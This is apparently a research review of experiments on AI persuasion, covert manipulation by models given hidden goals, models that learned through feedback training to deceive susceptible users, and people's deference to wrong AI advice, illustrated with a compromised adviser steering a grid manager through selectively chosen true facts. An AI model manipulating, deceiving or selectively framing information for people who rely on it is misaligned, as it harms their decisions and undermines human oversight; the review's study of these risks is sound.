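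When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Imitating successful dialogues had made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the models persuade. If so, a fact-checker who removed every false statement would improve the decision-maker's information but might leave the AI with much of its persuasive power. AIhub quotes David Rand, one of the senior researchers, as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

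### People who know the AI is trying to persuade them

In the theory of cheap talk, advice loses its influence once the listener knows the adviser always wants the same answer. A 2025 *Nature* study of voters by Lin and colleagues comes close to testing this. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still persuaded many of them.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. It also describes trials during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, where the shift was about 10 points. In Massachusetts,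 where the AI discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost. The AI moved people least on the American presidential race, where many had probably made up their minds.

Participants' response to an openly partisan AI was not necessarily irrational, because they could still learn from it if they thought some of its factual claims were true. But those claims were not always reliable. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the claims were less accurate when the AI argued for right-wing positions. Nature Asia quotes the two commentators as saying that this happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful.

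Suspicion makes people somewhat harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. This protects a decision-maker only if she has some reason to suspect her adviser.

### A disagreement about facts and evidence

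Lin and colleagues also found that their AI lost more than half its persuasive power when they barred it from using facts and evidence. This fits the *Science* trials, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a less regular pattern. It reports two experiments on support for a higher minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants, with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

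On immigration, conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported the AI's position by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video with a human speaker. On the minimum wage, the increases were 14 and about 6 points, but the human figure came from an earlier study, and Chen and colleagues adjusted it for differences between the samples. The videos lasted a minute at most, while the conversations typically had seven exchanges, so longer contact may explain some of the AI's advantage.

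Chen and colleagues also compared a plain instruction to persuade with an instruction to use information. In the first experiment, they took the information instruction word for word from the *Science* trials. It gave no advantage on average, because the models responded to it differently. The table shows the second experiment.

| Model | Shift with the plain instruction (percentage points) | Shift with the information instruction (percentage points) |
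|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The loss for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss as chance, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in the first experiment, falling from 17.1 to 12.7.

To find out why, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people moved. Urging people to do something, such as sign a petition, was associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain instruction. But an AI may suggest a petition only after the other person has begun to agree, which would make the suggestion a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

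Chen and colleagues suggest that their results differ partly because they tested newer models. They also question the *Nature* result, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. The safest reading is that AI models can persuade in more than one way. GPT-5 was most persuasive when it did not use large numbers of statistics, so an organisation that looked only for those would have missed it.

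### AI against trained persuaders

An AI adviser might compete with experienced human staff, who are harder to beat than a campaign video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. In the experiments on policy opinions, all of them were instructed to use information.

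| Human persuaders | Background | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 people from an online survey platform | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

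The human debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of debaters. Moving from opposition to support is closer to a changed decision than a shift of a few points on a scale.

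Next, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their messages became longer and they made about 54% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

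### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. It averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 either way.

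The tie suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say, and that message for message it argued about as well as a champion debater. Other evidence supports this. Slowing the AI reduced its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness.

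The number of claims cannot fully explain the results, however. If an increase of 1.6 claims was an increase of 54%, the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive than the AI's, or something else in their messages may have compensated. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it cannot show whether a fast AI with short messages, or a slow one with long messages, would have kept its lead.

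Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. This gives some support to the premise that decision-makers cannot check most of what an adviser tells them, though an engineer should be better at judging claims about her own network than a volunteer is at judging claims about national policy.

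An organisation could impose a similar restriction by limiting its adviser to short reports and delaying them. This would remove the advantage of volume, but the slowed AI still persuaded people about as well as coached champions did. A short report also leaves more out, which gives the AI more opportunity for selective framing. In an emergency, such as the intrusion at the substation, the manager may need the answer in less than 92 seconds.

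### Persuading people to give money

Because people can change their opinions without giving anything up, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a decision that cost a little money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

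Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The AI's advantage therefore extended beyond questionnaire answers to actual donations. But the sums were tiny, the cause was popular, and participants were donating from a bonus the researchers had just given them.

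### How long the effects lasted

In the *Science* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the expert trials, researchers asked 2,782 people for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

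Fading matters much more in an election campaign, where months may pass between a conversation and a vote, than when a person acts on advice at once. The duty manager needs to believe in the intrusion only until she gives the order. For slower decisions, such as those on policy or procurement, the fading gives officials a reason to wait and reconsider, provided that they do so without the same adviser. None of these trials measured the effect of consulting a persuasive AI every day for a year. Repeated contact could sustain the persuasion or lead the person to discount the AI's advice.

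### From survey volunteers to officials

The participants in these trials were members of the public, mostly recruited through an online platform, who exchanged text with a stranger for a few minutes. None was an official deciding a matter within their own responsibility. Such an official usually knows more about the subject, can consult colleagues and may have to justify the decision later. Knowledge may help people resist persuasion. In the expert trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the better-informed participants were not specialists, and a smaller lead over humans does not necessarily mean that the AI was less persuasive.

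Trust could also change the result. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. A minister's long-serving aide might be more persuasive than the AI, even though a champion debater could not be. But trust could also favour the AI if it had given the minister sound advice for years.

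The researchers doubt that many people would spend ten minutes discussing politics with an AI unless they were paid. This obstacle to mass persuasion largely disappears in an office, where an official consults an AI adviser as part of the job and may have no other way to get the information in time.

The trials also tested persuasion on political opinions, which differs from most official advice. People can reject an AI's case for a contested policy simply because they have different values. A manager judging whether intruders have reached a substation has no prior allegiance to defend, and the AI may be her main source of evidence. The trials cannot show whether this makes her easier to persuade, or whether she is harder to persuade because instruments and colleagues can contradict the AI.

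### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

In the expert trials, the AI outperformed debating champions and professional fundraisers, at least in writing. The trials did not test whether it could persuade people to act against their own interests. Agreeing with a policy position does not harm the person who agrees, and people often give small sums to charity willingly. Losing 21 pence is a cost, but it hardly counts as acting against one's own interests. A test would need people to give up something they valued without helping a cause they cared about, and researchers could not ethically run it with high stakes.

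If the prediction is right, an AI might be no better than a skilled human at talking an official into taking a bribe or knowingly breaking the law. That would protect decision-makers in some cases, but a misaligned or compromised adviser seldom needs to ask for anything of the kind. The duty manager wants to protect the network, so an adviser that falsely convinces her that there is an intrusion can lead her to cause a blackout while she believes she is doing her job.

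## Experiments on hidden aims and selective framing

In the trials of open persuasion, the AI argued openly for a side, which gave participants a reason to discount what it said. Someone who believes an adviser is neutral doesn't have that reason. A decision-maker with a misaligned or compromised AI adviser would usually believe it was neutral, because an organisation that knew of the fault would stop using the system. To study this situation, researchers give an AI a goal, hide the goal from participants and present the AI as an ordinary assistant.

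### A hidden aim in everyday decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant's help. Half of them dealt with purchases and half with emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Someone choosing a fitness tracker, for example, could pick a suitable model, one that looked like an online scam, one above the budget, or one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

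All three versions of the assistant were built on GPT-4o and given the participant's personality traits. The neutral agent was instructed to serve the user. The manipulative agent had a secret scoring scheme that awarded 100 points if the participant came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. It was also instructed to consider the participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. The third agent had the same scoring scheme and instructions as the manipulative agent, plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

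| Decisions | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Ended with the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 48.4% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 14.9% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 15.8% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 65.8% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 36.9% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 39.8% |

The percentages are shares of decisions, and each participant made three. Moves to a harmful option include moves from one harmful option to another, and the last column counts both people who kept the good option and those who switched to it. The figures come from the paper's detailed results table. The abstract gives different figures for financial decisions, 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, which would narrow the gap from 33.1 points to 26.5.

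The list of tactics made almost no difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people. But even the simpler manipulative agent also had a personality profile and orders to think about the person's weak points. The comparison shows that a list of tactics adds little when a capable model already has an objective, a profile and those orders. With about 38 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

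In the financial conversations, the third agent used its list mostly to shift emphasis. It dwelt on how pleasant the target product would be in 30% of its replies, drew attention away from drawbacks in 23%, and presented drawbacks as advantages in 16%. Only 4% of its replies contained invented information.

Few participants voiced any suspicion. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly whether the assistant had a motive of its own, but they searched participants' free comments for the idea. Of the 154 participants who had talked to an agent with a hidden aim, 23 (15%) mentioned it. More may have suspected something without writing it down. At least three-quarters of every group called the agent helpful. In the financial decisions, 11 of 38 people voiced suspicion of the agent with the tactics, compared with 5 of 38 for the one without. The tactics may therefore have made the hidden aim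 harder to conceal there, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

The participants were playing customers with invented needs and had no money at risk, so they had little reason to be careful. But they had one advantage over the duty manager, because the platform showed them a description of every option before the conversation began, while her adviser would probably write the descriptions as well.

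### What conversation adds to one-sided material

Google DeepMind tested its own Gemini 3 Pro in a much larger study. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each considered a public policy, an investment or a health product. In the investment task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one more powerful and the other with milder side effects.

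About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Another third talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The control group had no AI and read cards on a screen that were also one-sided. In the investment task, each person in this group saw six cards, three praising one fund and three criticising the other.

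Because no participant saw balanced material, the study can measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading but not how far the slant itself moved people. The table shows what share of those who started on the other side changed sides, and what share of all participants then committed money.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal, told not to deceive | AI with a hidden goal, told to manipulate |
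|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave money to a campaign on the policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked a bonus on the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up a bonus for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who changed sides divided by the number who did not. Compared with the cards, the AI told to manipulate multiplied the odds by 2.10 on policy, 3.44 on investments and 1.42 on health. The AI told not to deceive multiplied them by 1.83, 3.05 and 0.79, though the health result could be due to chance.

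The investment task also produced the largest effect on people who already leaned the AI's way. Of those who read the cards, 17% moved at least halfway from their starting point to putting everything in the fund they preferred, compared with 42% of those with the AI told not to deceive and 49% of those with the AI told to manipulate.

The health cards, which took the form of customer reviews, may have been harder for the AI to beat, since they moved more people than the cards in the other tasks. The AI also performed worse on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions on medical topics. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and rated its balance about 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 3.5 on the other two subjects. They may have resisted because they noticed the slant, but the study cannot separate that from the effect of boredom.

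The evidence on actions is weaker than the evidence on beliefs. Willingness to sign a petition on the policy was 34% among people who read a card and about 40% among those who talked to either AI. The investment task was the only one in which a conversation clearly made people more willing to commit money, and participants there staked their bonus on the division they chose. The campaigns, funds and supplements were all fictional, and the bonuses were worth a few pounds at most.

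Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, by signing up or paying, even though fewer of them hardened their existing views. Because these comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who read cards, they show that responses to one-sided material vary by country, but not whether an AI conversation adds more in one country than in another.

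### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

Akbulut and colleagues also had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the AI told not to deceive, yet the two were about equally successful at changing people's minds on policy.

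Part of the explanation may be that some techniques backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. A model may also turn to fear when a person is already resisting, in which case the appeal would result from the failure to persuade rather than cause it.

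The count is also imprecise. The language model that did the counting was correct on about 95% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with two human raters on only 57% of hard cases.

More important for AI advisers, the eight techniques don't include omitting facts. An adviser that never frightened or flattered anyone but mentioned only the facts on one side would score zero. Both versions of the AI argued for one side throughout, which may explain most of their influence. Sabour and colleagues' finding that extra tactics added little is consistent with this.

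The relation varies. The AI told to manipulate did better than the other AI at strengthening people's existing views on investments and at changing their minds about supplements. So an organisation that counts an adviser's manipulative phrases will learn something about how it communicates, but cannot infer from a low count that the adviser is harmless.

### Two true briefings

Suppose the alarm at the substation consists of two failed logins followed by a successful one. The network's records contain six relevant facts, and two advisers each report three of them.

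| Briefing in favour of a blackout | Briefing in favour of waiting |
|---|---|
| Someone has logged in to the substation's controls after two failed attempts. | A maintenance crew is working in the substation tonight. |
| An intruder who once got in this way destroyed two transformers. | Of the last 20 alarms like this with a crew on site, the crew set off 19. |
| Those repairs took nine days, while a blackout now would last three hours. | A blackout would cut off 40,000 homes and a hospital. |

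A manager who reads only the left-hand column will probably order the blackout, while one who reads only the right-hand column will probably wait. Every statement in both briefings is true, so a fact-checker would approve them.

To see what the omissions do, let p be the chance that there is an intruder, D the damage an intruder would cause and C the cost of a blackout. If a blackout would prevent all the damage, it is worth ordering when

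p × D > C.

In the records, p is 1 in 20, so the manager's standard justifies a blackout only if the damage would exceed 20 times the cost of the blackout. The left-hand briefing omits the 1 in 20 figure. If she guesses from it that p is 80%, she will order a blackout whenever the damage exceeds 1.25 times the cost. For any damage between 1.25 and 20 times the cost, she will therefore order a blackout when she would have waited if she had applied the same standard to the full records.

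The right-hand briefing gives her p but no information about D. If the damage would be 40 times the cost of a blackout, waiting is the wrong choice.

A check for completeness could catch either briefing, but the checker would have to know what else the records contain. One solution is a fixed form that requires every shutdown recommendation to state how many similar alarms had been genuine, how much damage an intrusion would do and what a blackout would cost. The manager could then see from an empty box that a fact was missing. This resembles the officer's rule of refusing requests without a certificate, and it covers only the omissions that the form's designers foresaw. A rival adviser instructed to argue the opposite case could also supply the three missing facts, if it had access to the same records.

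### Slanted summaries, chatbots and writing assistants

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured the effect of differences in emphasis. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four disputed health topics. Each page had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, an AI summary that emphasised harms, or no summary.

Compared with no summary, the favourable and unfavourable summaries each moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in their own direction, leaving the two groups of readers about half a standard deviation apart. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random reader of the favourable summary would be more favourable than a random reader of the unfavourable one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the summaries had no effect. The effect is modest, but it came from a single summary that participants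 did not have to read closely.

The summaries that emphasised harms also reduced people's willingness to act and their support for related policies. Those that emphasised benefits had no clear effect on either, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was small enough to be due to chance. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle. Favourable summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI in general. An official who consults an AI on an unfamiliar subject because it has been reliable before belongs to both groups.

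*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research showing that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow it, although they can still check the sources.

Talking to a politically biased chatbot has similar effects. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) compared neutral chatbots with liberal and conservative ones. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative positions than Democrats who talked to a neutral one, and Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot became less favourable. Republicans who talked to a conservative chatbot did not differ clearly from the neutral group, perhaps because they already agreed with it. Only about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so most of the influence must have come from its other answers.

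Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes towards the AI's position. This matters for safeguards that require an official to justify her decision in her own words. If an AI adviser suggests sentences as she types, the justification may record the AI's reasoning under her name, and writing it may also help to convince her.

Like the trials of open persuasion, these experiments measured the effects of brief contact, so they cannot show how a small but constant slant would influence an office where staff read AI summaries every day.

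### Steering that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the AI its slant, but an AI adviser might also acquire one in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval, although nobody had told them to. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and using other models to filter out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

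Selective behaviour of this kind is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who tests the model with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including no susceptible ones. The auditor would need about 150 users to bring that chance below 5%.

The experiment used simulated users, so it cannot show how often commercial training has this result. But an organisation could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose the electricity company regularly retrained its adviser on which recommendations the managers had accepted. Training would reward whatever wins acceptance, including omissions that make a weak case look strong. The company might take the rising acceptance rate as a sign that the advice was improving.

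Later work suggests that giving a model a goal can be enough to make it manipulate, even without special training. Besides their human trials, Akbulut and colleagues ran conversations between Gemini and simulated participants. When Gemini's task was to help the participant decide, 1.9% of its replies contained one of the eight techniques. The rate rose nearly twelvefold, to 22.3%, when Gemini had a side to promote but no instruction to manipulate, and it reached 64.5% with that instruction. Gemini used the techniques far less often with real participants, so the absolute rates may be unrealistic.

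Models can slant material even when they have no side to promote. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the chatbot made the summary more positive. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries by several language models with summaries by people and found that the models framed events in a particular light more often, even in science and public health, where readers expect neutrality. A consistent tilt of this kind can affect the decisions of readers who see only the summary, even if it serves no one's plan.

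Professionals have also encountered persuasion they did not request. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026, *Harvard Business Review*) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged an AI's analysis, the models argued harder for it instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, even when the analysis was wrong. A consultant could not tell from such a reply whether the model was defending an honest mistake or pursuing a hidden aim.

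## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

To find out how often people notice that an adviser is wrong, researchers set problems with known answers and have the adviser answer some of them incorrectly. Participants give the final answers, and the researchers count how many of the wrong answers they adopt. These experiments directly test whether decision-makers can check what an adviser tells them, because adopting a wrong diagnosis is a mistake, unlike changing one's mind about the minimum wage.

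### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. In each trial, one person attempted one puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

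Each participant tried seven puzzles. Most participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The often-quoted figure of about 80% comes only from this experiment. Across all three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they looked up. They rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of these cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. The pooled figure is lower partly because it includes people who were paid for accuracy and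 given feedback.

| First experiment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage than the 80%. The chatbot gave wrong answers that people tend to think of themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake without it. But the drop understates the effect on people who relied on the chatbot, because it includes puzzles that people answered without opening it. In the second experiment, among people who used the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit, 80.0% of answers were correct when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

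Using a chatbot like this can still be sensible. If it is right with probability r, someone with access to it solves a share

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r)

of the puzzles, in per cent. This exceeds 45.8 whenever r is above about 0.36. An adviser that makes random mistakes can therefore be wrong more often than right and still improve the average decision. The calculation offers no comfort if the mistakes fall on the decisions that matter most.

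The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the advice was wrong. It averaged 77.0% with a chatbot and 65.3% without one, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Nor did it fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. Such an admission is usually what prompts a duty manager to telephone the substation.

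A 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not clearly make them more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they had looked up, compared with 74.6% without the limit. But when the chatbot was wrong, frequent users under time pressure solved only 12.1% of the puzzles, while people with the same limit and no chatbot solved 32.6%.

In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had looked up, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were more discerning and not just more suspicious. Wrong advice still lowered their scores. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong and 64.2% with no chatbot, a gap of 19 points,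 compared with 12 points in the control group. Money and feedback made people better at reasoning in general, but there is no sign that they reduced the damage from bad advice. Because Shaw and Nave always combined the two, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Physicians and planted errors

Physicians have more reason to dispute a chatbot's advice than volunteers solving a puzzle about the price of a ball, because they have professional knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

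The physicians offered flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered unaltered ones scored 84.9%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

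Experience helps people catch wrong advice, but only to a limited degree. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
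|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to resist it, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to human advisers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. If people also follow wrong advice from humans, replacing the AI with a human consultant would not by itself solve the problem, though a single consultant advises far fewer people.

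Some specialists are better at catching wrong advice. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports on cardiologists who worked with Google's medical model AMIE. They judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, which they usually identified. Their assessments also contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. However, the model's errors arose naturally, and many were mild. The model also corrected itself when cardiologists asked about its errors, whereas an adviser with a hidden aim might defend them. The 6.5% figure leaves out any errors the cardiologists missed.

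Counting how often people agree with a wrong adviser can overstate the adviser's influence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of those 120 (77.5%), which looks much like Shaw and Nave's result. However, the AI had overturned a correct diagnosis in only 12 of the 93. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, probably because the case was hard for everyone.

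The pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so those 12 cases mean that the wrong advice overturned at least 31% of their correct diagnoses. They were at low risk overall because the AI was rarely wrong, not because they were good at noticing its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, reports that wrong advice overturned a correct earlier judgement in 7% of cases, which suggests that the figure depends heavily on the task and on how researchers count.

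### Recruiters, civil servants and aircraft spotters

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, biased advice may contain no mistake that anyone could find in a single case. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races whose qualifications were comparable. Without an AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose the groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor or unimportant. Since the candidates were about equally good, each choice was defensible, and the bias was visible only across many choices.

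The participants in that experiment were not necessarily recruiters, but for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants described putting their company's interests before fairness. An overseer may therefore let a bias through because she doesn't notice it or because she doesn't think correcting it is her job, and better detection would help only in the first case.

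Results from public administration are less uniform. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them a reason to doubt it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, with 904 members of the public, participants followed advice more readily when it agreed with stereotypes about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence", and it occurred with both kinds of adviser.

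Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They suggest that officials were more alert because the study came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. If they are right, people can learn to resist one kind of bad advice, but these officials did so only after a national scandal, and the lesson may not extend to advice that is wrong in other ways. Where selective adherence does occur, a manipulative adviser could easily exploit it by recommending what the reader already half believes.

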